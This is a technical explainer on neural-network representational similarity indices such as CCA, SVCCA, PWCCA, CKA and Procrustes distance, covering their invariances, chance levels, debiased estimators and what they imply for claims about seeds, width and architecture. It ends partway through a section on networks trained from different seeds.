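# Do published claims about seeds, width, depth and architecture hold up when they rest on representational similarity indices?

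## The claims and how similarity between networks is measured

A representational similarity index is a formula that compares the internal activity of two neural networks, or of two layers in one network, and returns a single number. Since 2017, researchers have used these indices to study whether networks that perform equally well also work alike internally. Most published answers use canonical correlation analysis (CCA) or centered kernel alignment (CKA), which *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) calls a dominant tool for such comparisons. Some of the answers conflict, partly because CCA and CKA measure different things.

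### Networks, layers and four families of claims

A neural network passes an input, such as an image, through a sequence of layers. Each layer consists of neurons, and each neuron produces one number per input, called its activation. Width is the number of neurons in a layer, and depth is the number of layers. Training starts from random weights (the strengths of the connections between neurons) and adjusts them until the outputs fit the training examples. The seed is the number that determines the starting weights and usually the order of the examples, so two runs that differ only in their seed end with different weights.

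The disputed studies mostly concern image classifiers. A convolutional network slides small filters across the image. The outputs of one filter at all positions form a channel, and the network's width is its number of channels. A ResNet is a convolutional network with skip connections, paths that add a layer's input to its output. A vision transformer also has skip connections, but it cuts the image into patches and combines them through self-attention, a learned weighting that can link distant parts of the image even in the lowest layers.

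To compare layers, researchers feed the same inputs to both networks and record the activations. Klabunde, Schumacher and colleagues (2023), in *Similarity of Neural Network Models*, a survey of the field, define a representation as the resulting matrix for one layer, with one row per input and one column per neuron. Four families of claims rest on comparing such matrices:

- Seeds: Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, concluded that networks trained from different seeds have similar representations at corresponding layers, against Raghu, Gilmer and colleagues (2017), in *SVCCA*, and *Towards Understanding Learning Representations* (2018), which they read as evidence of little similarity between intermediate layers.
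- Width: Morcos, Raghu and Bengio (2018), in *Insights on representational similarity in neural networks with canonical correlation*, found that wide networks trained from different seeds end up more alike than narrow ones do, and Kornblith's group reported the same with CKA a year later.
- Depth and width together: Nguyen, Raghu and Kornblith (2020), in *Do Wide and Deep Networks Learn the Same Things?*, found that very wide or very deep networks develop a block structure, a long run of layers that look nearly identical to each other and unlike anything in another trained network.
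- Architecture: Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, found that vision transformers have more uniform representations from bottom to top than ResNets, and that their lower layers compute different features.

### Why matching neuron to neuron fails

The numbering of neurons in a layer is arbitrary. Shuffling the neurons, and shuffling their outgoing weights in the same way, gives a network that computes exactly the same function. Two layers therefore cannot be compared by matching neuron 1 in one with neuron 1 in the other.

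In *Convergent Learning*, Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015) tried to undo the shuffle in four copies of a convolutional network trained on the ImageNet photographs from different starting weights. The four had nearly equal accuracy, between 58.65% and 58.84%. For each unit in one network, the team looked for the most strongly correlated unit in the same layer of another. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3, and the other convolutional layers had the same spread. So the networks shared a core of features, but each also had features without a counterpart.

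Li's team suggested one reason for the failures. One network might use six filters to cover the variety of human faces while another uses five. Both sets span the same space of patterns, but a one-to-one pairing leaves the sixth filter with an almost unrelated partner. As evidence, they found that groups of units spanned low-dimensional subspaces that recurred across networks, while the individual directions within those subspaces did not. Khaous and Wisniewski (2026) describe the general problem in *A Better Metric Will Not Save You*. The two networks have no coordinate system in common, and the layers may not even have the same number of neurons, so there is nothing to correlate directly. An index has to compare either the spaces that the neurons span or the way each network arranges the inputs relative to one another.

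### Five indices

Let $X$ be the first representation, a matrix with one row for each of the $n$ inputs and one column for each of the $p$ neurons. Let $Y$ be the second, with the same inputs in the same order and $q$ neurons, where $p \le q$. Researchers first center both matrices by subtracting each column's mean from its entries.

CCA finds a weighted sum of the neurons in $X$ and a weighted sum of the neurons in $Y$ that correlate as strongly as possible across the inputs. That correlation is $\rho_1$. A second pair of weighted sums, uncorrelated with the first, gives $\rho_2$, and the procedure continues up to $\rho_p$. Mean squared CCA condenses the list into one number:

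$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}} = \frac{1}{p}\sum_{i=1}^{p}\rho_i^2$$

Every direction in the smaller layer counts equally here, however faint the activity along it. In their 2017 paper Raghu and colleagues illustrated the trouble with a layer A of 50 dimensions and two layers of 200 dimensions, B and C. Both contain all of A. The other 150 dimensions of B are noise, while those of C carry useful information, yet CCA between A and B gives exactly the same coefficients as CCA between A and C. Their remedy, singular vector CCA (SVCCA), starts by discarding the weak directions. It keeps only the principal components (the directions ranked by how much of the variance they carry) that together explain 99% of the variance in each layer, runs CCA on what remains, and averages the correlations without squaring them. With $k$ for the smaller number of directions kept:

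$$\bar\rho_{\mathrm{SVCCA}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\rho_i$$

Morcos and colleagues thought that this average still mixed signal with noise. They observed that many of the correlations between a layer during training and the same layer at the end kept changing long after the network's accuracy had settled, and they took the unsettled directions for noise. Projection-weighted CCA (PWCCA) therefore gives each correlation a weight that reflects how much of the original activity its direction accounts for:

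$$\rho_{\mathrm{PW}} = \frac{\sum_i \alpha_i\rho_i}{\sum_i \alpha_i},\qquad \alpha_i = \sum_j |\langle h_i, x_j\rangle|$$

Here $x_j$ is the column of $X$ that holds neuron $j$'s activations, and $h_i$ is the $i$-th weighted sum that CCA found in $X$, scaled to length one. The weights come from $X$ alone, so swapping the two networks can change the score.

Linear CKA begins with pairs of inputs. The Gram matrix $XX^{\top}$ has one entry for every pair, the dot product of their two rows, and so tabulates which inputs the layer treats as alike. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two Gram matrices when one reads each as a single long vector:

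$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\langle \mathrm{vec}(XX^{\top}),\,\mathrm{vec}(YY^{\top})\rangle}{\|XX^{\top}\|_F\,\|YY^{\top}\|_F}=\frac{\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2}{\|X^{\top}X\|_F\,\|Y^{\top}Y\|_F}$$

$\|\cdot\|_F$ is the Frobenius norm, the square root of the sum of all squared entries. Because the two forms are equal, comparing tables of inputs amounts to summing the squared dot products of each neuron in one layer with each neuron in the other.

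Procrustes distance is the easiest of the five to picture. Rotate one cloud of points onto the other as well as possible, then measure what is left over:

$$d^2=\min_{Q^{\top}Q=I}\|Y-XQ\|_F^2=\|X\|_F^2+\|Y\|_F^2-2\,\|X^{\top}Y\|_*$$

The nuclear norm $\|\cdot\|_*$ is the sum of a matrix's singular values, the factors by which it stretches space along its own axes. The analyst must first bring layers of different widths to a common width. *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing* (Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, 2021) scales each representation to a Frobenius norm of 1, so $d^2$ lies between 0 and 2. The corresponding similarity, $\|X^{\top}Y\|_*/(\|X\|_F\|Y\|_F)$, ranges from 0 to 1, like the other indices.

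The five differ in which changes to a layer leave the score untouched. Klabunde's survey arranges these changes in a hierarchy: reordering the neurons is a special case of rotating (or reflecting) the space of activations, and rotation is a special case of an invertible linear map, which may also stretch some directions and shrink others. An index that is invariant to a change cannot tell apart two representations that differ only by that change. None of the five responds to a reordering of the neurons or, thanks to the centering, to a constant added to a neuron's activations. On the rest they part ways, as Kornblith's group set out for all of them except Procrustes distance:

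| Index | Unchanged by rotation | Unchanged by uniform rescaling | Unchanged by any invertible linear map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean squared CCA | yes | yes | yes |
| SVCCA | yes | yes | only if the kept components span the same space |
| PWCCA | no | yes | no |
| Linear CKA | yes | yes | no |
| Procrustes distance | yes | after normalization | no |

The two "no" entries for PWCCA apply only to the network that supplies the weights. Applying any invertible map to the other network's representation doesn't change the PWCCA score.

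### Should stretching count as a difference?

The argument for ignoring every invertible linear map is that the next layer's weights can undo it. A layer's activations $X$ normally pass first through the next layer's weights $W$, giving the output $\sigma(XW+\beta)$, where $\beta$ is a constant and $\sigma$ is a nonlinear function. If an invertible matrix $A$ changes the activations to $XA$, replacing $W$ with $A^{-1}W$ keeps the output the same for every input, because $XAA^{-1}W = XW$. On this view, $X$ and $XA$ are the same representation, and an index should not score them as different. Both CCA papers, from 2017 and 2018, use CCA for this reason.

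Kornblith and colleagues accept the algebra but object that it leaves out training, which is sensitive to scale. Even in a linear model, gradient descent (the step-by-step adjustment of the weights) learns first along the directions in which the input varies most. If training stops early, or if the model has more parameters than the data can determine, the final solution depends on how large the inputs were. The layers above would therefore learn something different if the activations were stretched. Rotating the activations doesn't change the distribution of training runs, provided the random starting weights favor no direction.

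Their other argument is that scale carries information. When they trained two networks from different seeds on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small images in ten classes, the largest principal components of an intermediate layer looked much the same in both. The Euclidean distances between images depend mainly on those large components, and the distances are useful in practice, since methods such as style transfer rely on them. An index invariant to all invertible maps throws this away. It gives the same score to two networks that agree only in their largest components as to two that agree only in their smallest. (It also stops discriminating altogether once a layer has as many neurons as there are inputs, a practical failure that has spoiled real comparisons.)

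Both sides seem right about different questions. The size of the activations along a direction doesn't affect what a later layer could in principle extract, because a large enough weight can amplify a faint signal, but it matters a great deal for what training has made prominent. A paper that says only that two networks "learn similar representations" usually hasn't specified which question it is answering, so the choice of index determines this implicitly.

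### CKA and CCA as sums over principal components

The difference becomes exact once both indices are in terms of principal components. Let $u_X^i$ be the $i$-th component of $X$, written as a list of values over the inputs and scaled to length one, and let $\lambda_X^i$ be the variance it carries, up to a constant factor that cancels. Kornblith and colleagues show that

$$R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}=\frac{1}{p}\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2$$

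$$\mathrm{CKA}=\frac{\sum_{i}\sum_{j}\lambda_X^i\lambda_Y^j\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2}{\sqrt{\sum_i(\lambda_X^i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_j(\lambda_Y^j)^2}}$$

The term $\langle u_X^i,u_Y^j\rangle^2$ is the squared correlation between one component of the first network and one of the second. CCA sums these terms over all pairs with equal weight, while CKA multiplies each term by the variances of both components before summing. If every component is first rescaled to equal variance, CKA equals CCA up to a constant factor.

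Because CKA multiplies the variances of the components it compares, a component much larger than the rest dominates the score. Nguyen and colleagues point out that as the first component's share of the variance approaches 1 in both layers, CKA reduces to the squared correlation between the two first components, and the other components no longer affect the score.

A small example shows how far apart the indices can be. Take two layers of two neurons each. Both have one principal component with variance 10 and one with variance 1. Suppose first that the networks have only the large component in common, so that the large components correlate perfectly and all other pairs are uncorrelated. The numerator of CKA is then $10\times10\times1=100$, the denominator is $\sqrt{101}\times\sqrt{101}=101$, and CKA is 0.99. CCA finds one perfect correlation and one of zero, and averages them to 0.5. For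 Procrustes similarity the relevant singular value is $\sqrt{10}\times\sqrt{10}=10$ and the total variance is 11, which gives 0.91. Now suppose that the networks have only the small component in common:

| Index | Only the large component in common | Only the small component in common |
|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | 100/101 = 0.99 | 1/101 = 0.01 |
| Procrustes similarity | 10/11 = 0.91 | 1/11 = 0.09 |
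| PWCCA | 0.76 | 0.24 |
| SVCCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Mean squared CCA | 0.5 | 0.5 |

SVCCA does no better than plain CCA here because the large component explains only 91% of the variance, so the 99% rule keeps both.

When components match perfectly or not at all and the variances agree, as in this example, mean squared CCA is the fraction of directions that the two networks share. Procrustes similarity is the fraction of variance they share, and CKA is the fraction of squared variance they share. "Similar" therefore means something different under each index, and all three meanings are valid.

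The gap widens when there are many small components. If a hundred components of variance 0.1 each replace the single small one, and the networks again share only the large one, CKA is still 100/101, or 0.99. Procrustes similarity falls to 10/20, or 0.5, and mean squared CCA to 1/101, or 0.01. Two layers can therefore have a CKA of 0.99 even though they agree along one direction and disagree along a hundred others, which together hold half of the variance.

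Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived the general rule behind these numbers and tested it on electrode recordings from five experiments with monkeys. They replaced one principal component of a recording with noise of the same variance and compared the altered data with the original. As the formulas predict, CKA fell by an amount proportional to the square of that component's variance, while Procrustes similarity fell by an amount proportional to the variance itself. They also started from pure noise and adjusted it step by step to raise its score against a recording. The noise took on the recording's weaker components only at scores close to 1 when they maximized CKA, but much sooner when they maximized a Procrustes score. Because the result follows from the algebra, it applies equally to layers of artificial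 networks.

*Contravariance Theory* (2026) proves that a high enough linear CKA guarantees a close Procrustes fit, and notes that the two scores are not identical away from 1. The example with a hundred small components shows that 0.99 may not be high enough. Inferring a high CKA from a high Procrustes score seems safer. Cloos's group mapped the possible combinations of the two scores for only one recording, and there a high Procrustes score always came with a high CKA, while a high CKA was compatible with a wide range of Procrustes scores.

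### Five checks, in order

A reader can test a published similarity claim in five steps. The order matters because if a claim fails an early step, there is nothing left to examine in the later ones.

1. Find out exactly what the researchers compared: which layers, at which point inside each layer, and on which inputs. Khaous and Wisniewski measured how much the inputs can matter in a setting with a known right answer, the acoustic layout of vowels in fifteen languages. Trained speech models matched that layout better than simple spectral features did, by 0.0545 on their scale. Changing which vowel categories entered the comparison, with the number of categories fixed, moved this gap by 0.146 on average. They used a relative of CKA that correlates tables of distances, and they pooled inputs into categories, which studies of image classifiers seldom do, so the size of the effect may not carry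 over. Their reasoning does carry over: no invariance of an index can repair a choice that someone made before the matrices existed.

2. Find the chance level, the score that two representations with nothing in common would get with the same number of inputs and the same dimensionality. It can lie well above zero. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* warns that raw scores are biased when inputs are few and dimensions many, and that picking the best match among many pairs of layers inflates them further. *Signal-to-Noise Ratio and Sample Size Govern Representational Alignment in Neural Networks* (2026) likewise lists the sensitivity of CKA to the ratio of neurons to inputs as a known source of spurious similarity.

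3. Ask what drives the score. For CKA this means checking how much of the variance the first few components hold, then removing them and computing the score again. The absolute value is a poor guide. Cloos and colleagues asked what score an artificial dataset needed before a decoder could recover most of the information about the monkey's task. A Procrustes score above 0.5 was enough for one recording, and another required more than 0.8. For that second recording, even a CKA near 1 did not guarantee that the information was there.

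4. See whether another index agrees. Ding and colleagues report that the common indices conflict even on whether networks that differ only in their starting weights learn similar representations. A second index is most informative when it has different invariances. *Comparing and Integrating Different Notions of Representational Correspondence in Neural Systems* (2025) orders several measures by the freedom they allow in mapping one network onto the other, from pairing single neurons, through rotation, to any linear map. Agreement between CKA and Procrustes distance is fairly weak support, because both permit rotations and both favor large components. A high CKA beside a low CCA is worth pursuing: either the networks agree only in their large components, or the small ones are noise that CCA counts at full weight.

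5. See whether behavior agrees. Ding's group propose that an index should respond to changes that affect what a network can do and stay still under changes that do not, which one can test by measuring accuracy alongside similarity. The inference from behavior runs mainly one way, as Klabunde and colleagues explain. If two networks give different outputs, their representations must differ at some layer, unless the final classification layer accounts for the whole difference. Two networks with the same outputs may still have reached them through quite different representations, so matching predictions cannot confirm a high similarity score, while diverging predictions can cast doubt on one.

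## Setting up a comparison and finding its chance level

The same index applied to the same two networks can give very different scores, depending on the inputs, how the researchers turn a layer's activity into a matrix, and how they estimate the index from a limited sample. These choices also determine the chance level, which can be close to zero or close to one.

### Inputs, positions and training runs

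In *Objective drives the consistency of representational similarity across datasets*, Ciernik and colleagues (2025) compared 64 pretrained vision models on 23 image datasets. One group, mostly models trained with class labels, were highly similar on photographs of pets and much less similar on ImageNet. Another group, trained without labels, was most similar on satellite images and microscope slides. A similarity score therefore describes two networks on a particular dataset and may not carry over to another.

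They also tested how many images it takes to get a stable score. They drew subsets of ImageNet with between 1 and 40 images from each of its 1,000 classes and measured how much the scores changed from one size to the next. Linear CKA became stable at 10 images per class, or 10,000 in all. A variant of CKA that gives weight only to near neighbors became stable at 30,000. For six of the models, they then drew 500 random subsets of 10,000 images, and linear CKA stayed stable for every pair. They took most of their representations from the last layers before the output, so 10,000 images may not be enough for a layer with far more dimensions.

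In a convolutional network, researchers can flatten each channel's grid of activations, so that every combination of channel and position counts as a separate neuron, or average over positions, so that each channel counts as one neuron. Two photographs of the same object in different corners may produce activations that look different after flattening but similar after averaging. Flattening also makes the matrix much larger. A layer with 96 channels on the 32 × 32 grid of a CIFAR-10 image has 98,304 neurons after flattening and 96 after averaging.

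A third option is to make each position a separate row. Kornblith and colleagues did the equivalent for translation models, using 75,804 tokens (words or pieces of words) from 3,000 sentences as rows. This gives many more rows, but tokens from the same sentence share a context, so they carry less information than the same number of unrelated inputs would.

The number of training runs matters separately. Kornblith's group trained ten networks of a type and averaged CKA over all 45 pairs. These are not 45 independent observations, because each network takes part in nine of them, and one unusual training run shifts all nine. Suppose that the score for networks $i$ and $j$ is $S_{ij}=\mu+a_i+a_j+e_{ij}$. Here $a_i$ is the effect of network $i$, with variance $\sigma_a^2$, and $e_{ij}$ is variation peculiar to the pair, with variance $\sigma_e^2$. The average over all pairs of $N$ networks then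 has variance

$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar S)=\frac{4\sigma_a^2}{N}+\frac{2\sigma_e^2}{N(N-1)}$$

Only the second term shrinks with the number of pairs. If all the variation comes from the networks, the average score across ten networks has a variance of $0.4\,\sigma_a^2$. Dividing the variance of a single score, $2\sigma_a^2$, by the 45 pairs would give $0.044\,\sigma_a^2$, and a standard error three times too small. Kornblith's group reported jackknife errors instead. A jackknife over networks leaves out one network at a time, along with its nine pairs, and estimates the error from how much the average changes. Adding images makes each score more precise, but measuring how much the result varies between training runs requires more runs.

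### Why CCA fails when neurons outnumber inputs

Kornblith and colleagues proved that an index unchanged by any invertible linear map cannot distinguish representations when a layer has at least as many neurons as there are inputs. Let $X$ and $Y$ be two representations with $n$ rows and $p \ge n$ columns, and assume that in each, no row is a weighted sum of the others, as is normally true of real activations of this shape.

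1. The $n$ rows of $X$ are independent vectors in a space of $p$ dimensions. Add $p-n$ further rows to complete a basis of that space. The result, $X'$, is a square matrix with an inverse.
2. Extend $Y$ to an invertible matrix $Y'$ in the same way.
3. Let $A=X'^{-1}Y'$. This matrix is invertible, and $X'A=Y'$.
4. The first $n$ rows of that equation read $XA=Y$.
5. The index ignores $A$, so for any third representation $Z$, $s(X,Z)=s(XA,Z)=s(Y,Z)$.

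The proof doesn't require $Y$ to come from a network, so a table of random numbers would get the same score as $X$. Centering lowers the threshold by one, since columns that sum to zero can vary in only $n-1$ dimensions. Once either layer reaches that width, every canonical correlation equals 1, so mean squared CCA and PWCCA both return 1. SVCCA avoids this result if discarding the minor components leaves fewer than $n-1$ directions in both layers. The theorem doesn't apply to CKA or Procrustes distance, because the map $A$ will usually stretch the space and both measures are sensitive to stretching.

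The flattened layer has 98,304 neurons, which puts it over the threshold even with all 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Kornblith's group compared CCA and CKA on the training set rather than the 10,000 test images because CCA is so sensitive to the number of examples.

### The chance level of CCA

CCA scores are already inflated well below the threshold. Suppose that the $q$ neurons of $Y$, the wider layer, produce independent Gaussian noise. After centering, their activations span a random $q$-dimensional subspace of the $n-1$ available dimensions. Any direction chosen without reference to $Y$ has, on average, a fraction $q/(n-1)$ of its squared length inside that subspace. Mean squared CCA averages this fraction over the $p$ directions of $X$, so for $q\le n-1$

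$$\mathbb{E}\left[R^2_{\mathrm{CCA}}\right]=\frac{q}{n-1}$$

Two unrelated layers of 500 neurons score 0.5 on 1,000 images. SVCCA averages the correlations themselves, which are at least as large as their squares, so its chance level is higher for the same number of directions.

### The chance level of CKA

For linear CKA, start with $p$ neurons in $X$ and $q$ in $Y$, all independent Gaussians with variance 1. The numerator, $\|Y^{\top}X\|_F^2$, is the sum of $pq$ squared dot products. Each dot product adds up $n$ random terms that average zero, so its square is about $n$, and the numerator is about $pqn$. (*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* proves the exact version for covariances, which are the dot products divided by $n-1$: their squares sum to $pq/(n-1)$ on average.)

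In the denominator, $X^{\top}X$ has $p$ diagonal entries of about $n$, which contribute $pn^2$ to the sum of squares. It also has about $p^2$ entries off the diagonal, and their squares contribute $p^2n$. The total is $pn(n+p)$, and $Y$ gives $qn(n+q)$. Therefore

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\frac{pqn}{\sqrt{pn(n+p)\;qn(n+q)}}=\sqrt{\frac{pq}{(n+p)(n+q)}}$$

Real neurons are correlated, and some vary far more than others. The calculation still works if the effective dimensionality $D$ replaces the number of neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, define it as the participation ratio of the variances $\lambda_i$ of the principal components:

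$$D=\frac{\left(\sum_i\lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i\lambda_i^2},\qquad \mathrm{CKA}_{\text{chance}}\approx\sqrt{\frac{D_1D_2}{(n+D_1)(n+D_2)}}$$

$D$ equals the number of neurons if the variance is spread evenly over all directions, and falls toward 1 as a single component takes over. The two formulas give these chance levels for a pair of layers of the same size:

| Inputs | Neurons per layer | Effective dimensionality | Mean squared CCA | Ordinary linear CKA |
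|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 500 | 500 | 0.50 | 0.33 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 1 | 0.80 |
| 10,000 | 4,000 | 50 | 0.40 | 0.005 |
| 256 | 4,000 | 50 | 1 | 0.16 |

The bias in CKA depends on effective dimensionality, while the bias in CCA depends on the number of neurons, because CCA rescales every direction to the same variance. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* describes the chance level of CKA as growing with width, but its proof assumes uncorrelated neurons with equal variance, which makes width and effective dimensionality equal. In a trained network, the two can differ greatly. If widening a layer adds neurons but hardly any new directions of variance, the chance level of CKA hardly changes.

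Linear CKA is identical to the RV coefficient of 1976, and statisticians knew about this problem before anyone applied CKA to neural networks. *Measures of dependence between random vectors and tests of independence. Literature review* (2013) warns that the coefficient can be very high for unrelated data, and that its value isn't informative on its own because it depends on the sample size. It describes a simulation with 20 observations of two sets of 100 variables. For unrelated data of that size, the formula above gives an ordinary coefficient of 0.83.

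### The debiased estimator

The inflation comes from the diagonals of the Gram matrices. A diagonal entry compares an input with itself, so it is a squared length, which is always positive. Multiplying the diagonals of two Gram matrices entry by entry and adding the products therefore gives a positive sum even when the networks have nothing in common. The off-diagonal products average out to roughly zero for unrelated networks.

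The remedy is to count only pairs of different inputs. Let $K=XX^{\top}$ and $L=YY^{\top}$, let $\tilde K$ and $\tilde L$ be the same matrices with zeros on the diagonal, and let $\mathbf 1$ be a column of ones. The unbiased estimate of the numerator is

$$\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)=\frac{1}{n(n-3)}\left[\mathrm{tr}(\tilde K\tilde L)+\frac{\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\mathbf 1\,\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde L\mathbf 1}{(n-1)(n-2)}-\frac{2}{n-2}\mathbf 1^{\top}\tilde K\tilde L\mathbf 1\right]$$

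HSIC stands for Hilbert-Schmidt independence criterion, the unnormalized quantity behind CKA. The first term sums the products over pairs of different inputs, and the other two do the work of centering. Debiased CKA uses this estimate throughout:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{debiased}}=\frac{\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,L)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K,K)\,\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L,L)}}$$

For unrelated representations it scatters around zero and can be slightly negative.

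Nguyen and colleagues needed a further step, because the activations of a wide or deep network for a whole dataset do not fit in memory. They split the images into small batches, computed the three HSIC terms within each batch, and averaged each term over all $k$ batches before dividing:

$$\mathrm{CKA}_{\text{minibatch}}=\frac{\frac1k\sum_{b}\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,L_b)}{\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{b}\mathrm{HSIC}_1(K_b,K_b)}\,\sqrt{\frac1k\sum_{b}\mathrm{HSIC}_1(L_b,L_b)}}$$

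Nguyen and colleagues used batches of 256 images and passed over the test set ten times, shuffling the images into new batches each time. They proved that the batch averages converge to the value for the full dataset as the number of passes grows, but the proof depends on the unbiased estimator. With the ordinary estimator, every batch would have the chance level of a 256-image sample, and averaging more batches would not remove it. Chun and colleagues list both Nguyen's study and the 2021 comparison of vision transformers with convolutional networks among the work that used the debiased estimator. Inflation from too few images therefore can't explain the block structure or the reported differences between architectures.

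Debiasing has limits. A ratio of unbiased estimates is not itself exactly unbiased, although Chun's group found this error to be small. Their main concern is with recordings that capture only some of the neurons. If $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ neurons stand in for two much larger populations, debiased CKA comes out too low by a factor of about

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{\left(1+\frac{D_1-1}{Q_1}\right)\left(1+\frac{D_2-1}{Q_2}\right)}}$$

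If two populations have the same representation, with an effective dimensionality of 300, sampling 200 neurons from each gives an expected score of 0.40 rather than 1. Chun's group saw the same effect in monkeys when they compared two separate sets of electrodes from one brain region, where the true value should be 1. In an artificial layer, an analyst can record every neuron, so the problem arises only if they subsample the neurons or treat the layer as a sample from a larger one.

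### Shuffled inputs, and what correction left of brain comparisons

Real activations are not Gaussian, but anyone with the two matrices can measure their chance level directly. Shuffling the rows of one matrix pairs each image's activations in one network with a different image's activations in the other. This destroys any correspondence and leaves each representation otherwise intact. (If the rows are tokens or image positions, whole sentences or images have to move together.) The average of ordinary CKA over all possible shuffles is

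$$\frac{\sqrt{\hat D_1\hat D_2}}{n-1}$$

where $\hat D$ is the participation ratio measured on the sample itself. *Exact first moments of the RV coefficient by invariant orthogonal integration* (2022) works out the mean, variance, skewness and excess kurtosis for random rotations in place of shuffles. They depend only on the eigenvalues of the two Gram matrices, which allows a significance test without any shuffling. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* builds a general calibration on shuffles that works for any index.

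In *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024) compared a random matrix of 1,024 inputs and 1,024 features with other random matrices that had between 10 and 250,000 features. The formula for independent features predicts that ordinary CKA rises from 0.07 to 0.71 over that range. Debiased CKA stayed at zero for every number of features they tried.

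They then compared two convolutional networks, ResNet18 and CORnet-S, with fMRI and magnetoencephalography (MEG) recordings from people who had looked at the same pictures. The fMRI data covered 720 images and the MEG data 1,854. Ordinary CKA rose from layer to layer and suggested substantial agreement with both kinds of recording. But it was only slightly higher for real fMRI data than for shuffled data, and real and shuffled MEG data did not differ. After debiasing, the scores for MEG and for all shuffled data fell to zero, while small positive values remained for fMRI, mostly in the early visual areas. These values reproduced the earlier finding that early visual areas best match a network's lower layers and later areas best match its upper layers.

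Murphy and colleagues suggest that ordinary CKA detects a generalized structure of brain data, such as a typical fMRI response to looking at any picture. The shuffling formula offers a simpler explanation. The chance level depends only on the number of images and the effective dimensionality of each matrix, and shuffling changes neither. The formula also explains why random numbers scored higher than shuffled brain data in their tests, even after they gave each random column the mean and spread of a real recording site. Independent columns have a much higher effective dimensionality than real, correlated ones.

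Chun and colleagues note that debiased CKA gives zero for random matrices because it corrects for the limited number of images. It doesn't correct for the limited number of neurons, so the small values that remain after debiasing may be too low.

### Untrained networks and similarity in the raw images

A score can be far above the shuffled level without reflecting anything the networks learned. Both networks receive the same images, and images with similar pixels tend to have similar representations in the first few layers, even when the weights are random. Comparing trained networks with untrained ones controls for this. In Kornblith's experiments, networks trained on CIFAR-10 and the related CIFAR-100 had early layers that were similar to each other but much less similar to those of untrained networks.

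Cui, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounded Representation Similarity for Comparison of Neural Networks*, remove the similarity of the raw images directly. They compute a Gram matrix $K^0$ from the pixels and subtract as much of it as possible from each layer's Gram matrix $K$:

$$dK=K-\hat\alpha K^0,\qquad \hat\alpha=\frac{\langle\mathrm{vec}(K^0),\mathrm{vec}(K)\rangle}{\langle\mathrm{vec}(K^0),\mathrm{vec}(K^0)\rangle}$$

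The correction uses an ordinary regression of one table of similarities on another. It drops the negative eigenvalues of the residual, so that the residual is again a valid Gram matrix, and rescales it. CKA is then computed between the two corrected tables.

In their illustration, the first layers of two randomized ResNets had a CKA of 0.99. The first layers of a network trained on ImageNet and a copy trained further on CIFAR-10 had a CKA of 0.95, although they should be more alike. After the correction, the scores were 0.43 for the randomized pair and 0.72 for the trained pair. The illustration used just 20 images and the ordinary estimator, so part of the remaining 0.43 may be chance.

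A larger test asked whether the scores could separate related networks from random ones. Cui's group trained 50 ResNets on CIFAR-10 and compared each with a ResNet trained on ImageNet. They counted how many of the 50 pairs scored above the 95% range for pairs of random networks. They made the random networks in two ways, by adding heavy noise to the trained weights or by shuffling them:

| Block of the network | CKA, noise / shuffled weights | Corrected CKA, noise / shuffled weights |
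|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 2 | 94% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 3 | 0% / 100% | 100% / 100% |
| 4 | 0% / 28% | 100% / 100% |
| 5 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 4% |
| 6 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 2% |
| 7 and 8 | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |

In the third block, ordinary CKA detected every related pair when one kind of random network served as the baseline and none when the other did. In the deeper blocks the correction hardly helps. Cui and colleagues suspect that networks trained on different classes of images really do differ there. They also concede that subtracting a multiple of the pixel similarities may be too crude for layers that have transformed the image many times.

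It is debatable whether similarity inherited from the images is an error. If two networks both preserve the similarities among their inputs, their representations really are alike, and researchers can report this without correcting the index. To claim that training led both networks to the same features, they need the correction, or at least a comparison with untrained networks. The correction doesn't change the main pattern for networks that differ only in their seed. When Cui's group applied it to five ResNets trained on CIFAR-10 from different starting weights, each layer's best match in another network was still the corresponding layer.

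## Networks trained from different random seeds

Two networks that differ only in their random seed usually reach about the same accuracy. Three studies from 2015 to 2018 nevertheless found limited agreement between the middle layers of such networks, but Kornblith's group found strong agreement in 2019.

### Three studies that found limited agreement

Li and colleagues paired each channel in one network with its most strongly correlated channel in another. In the fourth convolutional layer, 92% of channels had no partner with a correlation above 0.5. Pairing channels by mutual information, which also captures nonlinear relationships, gave much the same pairs.

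A channel without a partner may still be a mixture of several channels in the other network. To test this, Li's team trained a linear map to predict the channels of one network from those of the other, with a penalty that pushed unneeded weights toward zero:

| Convolutional layer | Channels with no partner above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Prediction error, heaviest penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
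| 1 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.477 |

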